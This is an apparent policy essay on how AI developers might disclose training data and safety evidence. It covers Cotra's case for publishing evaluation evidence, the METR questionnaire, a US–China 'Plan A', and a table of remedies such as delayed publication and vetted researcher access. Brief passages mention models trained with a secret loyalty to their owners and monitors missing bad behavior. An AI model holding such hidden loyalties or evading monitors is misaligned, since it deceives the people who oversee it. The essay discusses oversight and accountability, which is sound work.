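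The food comparison has limits because researchers can spend months on a corpus, far longer than the seconds shoppers spend on a label. Researchers' searches of C4 and LAION-5B led to discoveries and a cleaner dataset. Shen and colleagues also cite signs of stricter enforcement of food labels in Mexico. Their evidence is a good argument against vague, unenforced rules, but not against disclosure in general. They recommend that each rule have one clear goal, a standard format and an agency with the staff and penalties to enforce it.

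### Cotra's case for sharing evidence and research

Ajeya Cotra's experience at METR suggests that the public loses useful scrutiny when only invited evaluators see the evidence. For its May 2026 report on four developers, METR sent them a questionnaire in which every question had to relate clearly to the risk of misaligned AI. According to Cotra, METR could not ask a company to "describe your training process in detail", although the answer might have revealed problems METR had not thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' replies. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss everything. When more people could join the discussion, after the redactions were settled, they raised many points that the small group had missed.

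These problems support Cotra's call for evaluators to publish their evidence. She considers private sharing between companies weaker, because people have tried it and found it very difficult. Her standard is demanding even for METR, which described how it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face but did not publish its prompts or code.

She finds *Plan A* attractive because it goes much further. The United States and China would regulate advanced AI together. Anyone could see the training code and designs and run experiments, but the weights would stay locked away, even from the researchers. Researchers at competing companies could spot a dangerous practice as it happened, and companies would find it much harder to train a model with a secret loyalty to their owners.

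Cotra acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would "willingly give up a huge chunk of its geopolitical lead against China". Keeping the weights secure would prevent theft of a finished model, but a government with enough chips could use the published method to train its own.

How much this matters depends on whether there is an agreement. Under *Plan A*, each country gives up secrets and gains the ability to check the other. If American companies published the same research on their own, Chinese developers could use it to catch up without having to disclose anything in return. The short lag of open-weight models suggests that American companies have less of a lead to lose than many people assume, unless their unreleased models are much further ahead.

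Cotra's case is therefore stronger for evidence about risk than for all research. The public can learn a good deal about safety from a description of how often a monitor missed bad behavior, while the same description would give a competitor little help in building a better model.

### Who should see what

Besides publishing a fact or hiding it from everyone, developers and lawmakers can delay its release, admit to withholding it or show it to selected people.

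| Remedy | Who sees the fact | Facts it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone, at release | Token counts, training compute, error rates of safety filters | Competitors see it too |
| Delayed publication | Everyone, later | Data mixtures, training settings, most chip details | Too late for decisions about the current model |
| Named omissions | Everyone learns what is missing and why | Licensors under confidential contracts, reinforcement-learning tasks | The fact itself stays hidden |
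| Regulator-only files | A government agency | Full source lists, allocation of compute, private datasets | The agency may lack the staff to check them |
| Vetted researcher access | Approved outsiders | Samples of data, training records, unreleased versions of a model | The developer may choose the researchers or limit what they publish |

The best reply to the competition argument is to delay publication. By Raschka's measure, several leading open-weight models were two to six months behind closed ones at launch, so competitors would probably match a model within a year even without its training details. Some methods stay valuable for longer because developers reuse them in the next model, and a developer could ask to withhold those.

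Stating what has been left out is the easiest remedy and works well with all the others. Hattingh points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover catastrophic risks, exempt trade secrets from disclosure. When a developer uses such an exemption and briefly states what it has withheld, readers can tell a secret from a subject the developer never examined.

Hattingh suggests that disclosure to regulators could serve part of the public interest behind AB 2013. This kind of disclosure would suit a full list of sources, which an agency could compare with publishers' complaints. It would not help the novelist who wants to know whether her own book was used unless the agency also answered questions from the public.

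Courts have already tried a form of restricted access. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by authors, the court protected OpenAI's training data from public disclosure, and xAI cites the order as evidence that such data is a trade secret. Shen and colleagues cite the same case because the court let the authors' side inspect the data under controlled conditions, even though the data was legitimately secret.

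One safety measure may need several of these remedies. Suppose a developer removes papers on dangerous viruses from its training data. It can publish the filter's error rates and the share of documents removed, give the exact settings to a regulator, and let approved biologists search the removed papers for mistakes. It can also disclose that it is withholding the list of search terms. Publishing that list after a delay would not solve the problem, because the terms could be just as useful to an attacker in five years.
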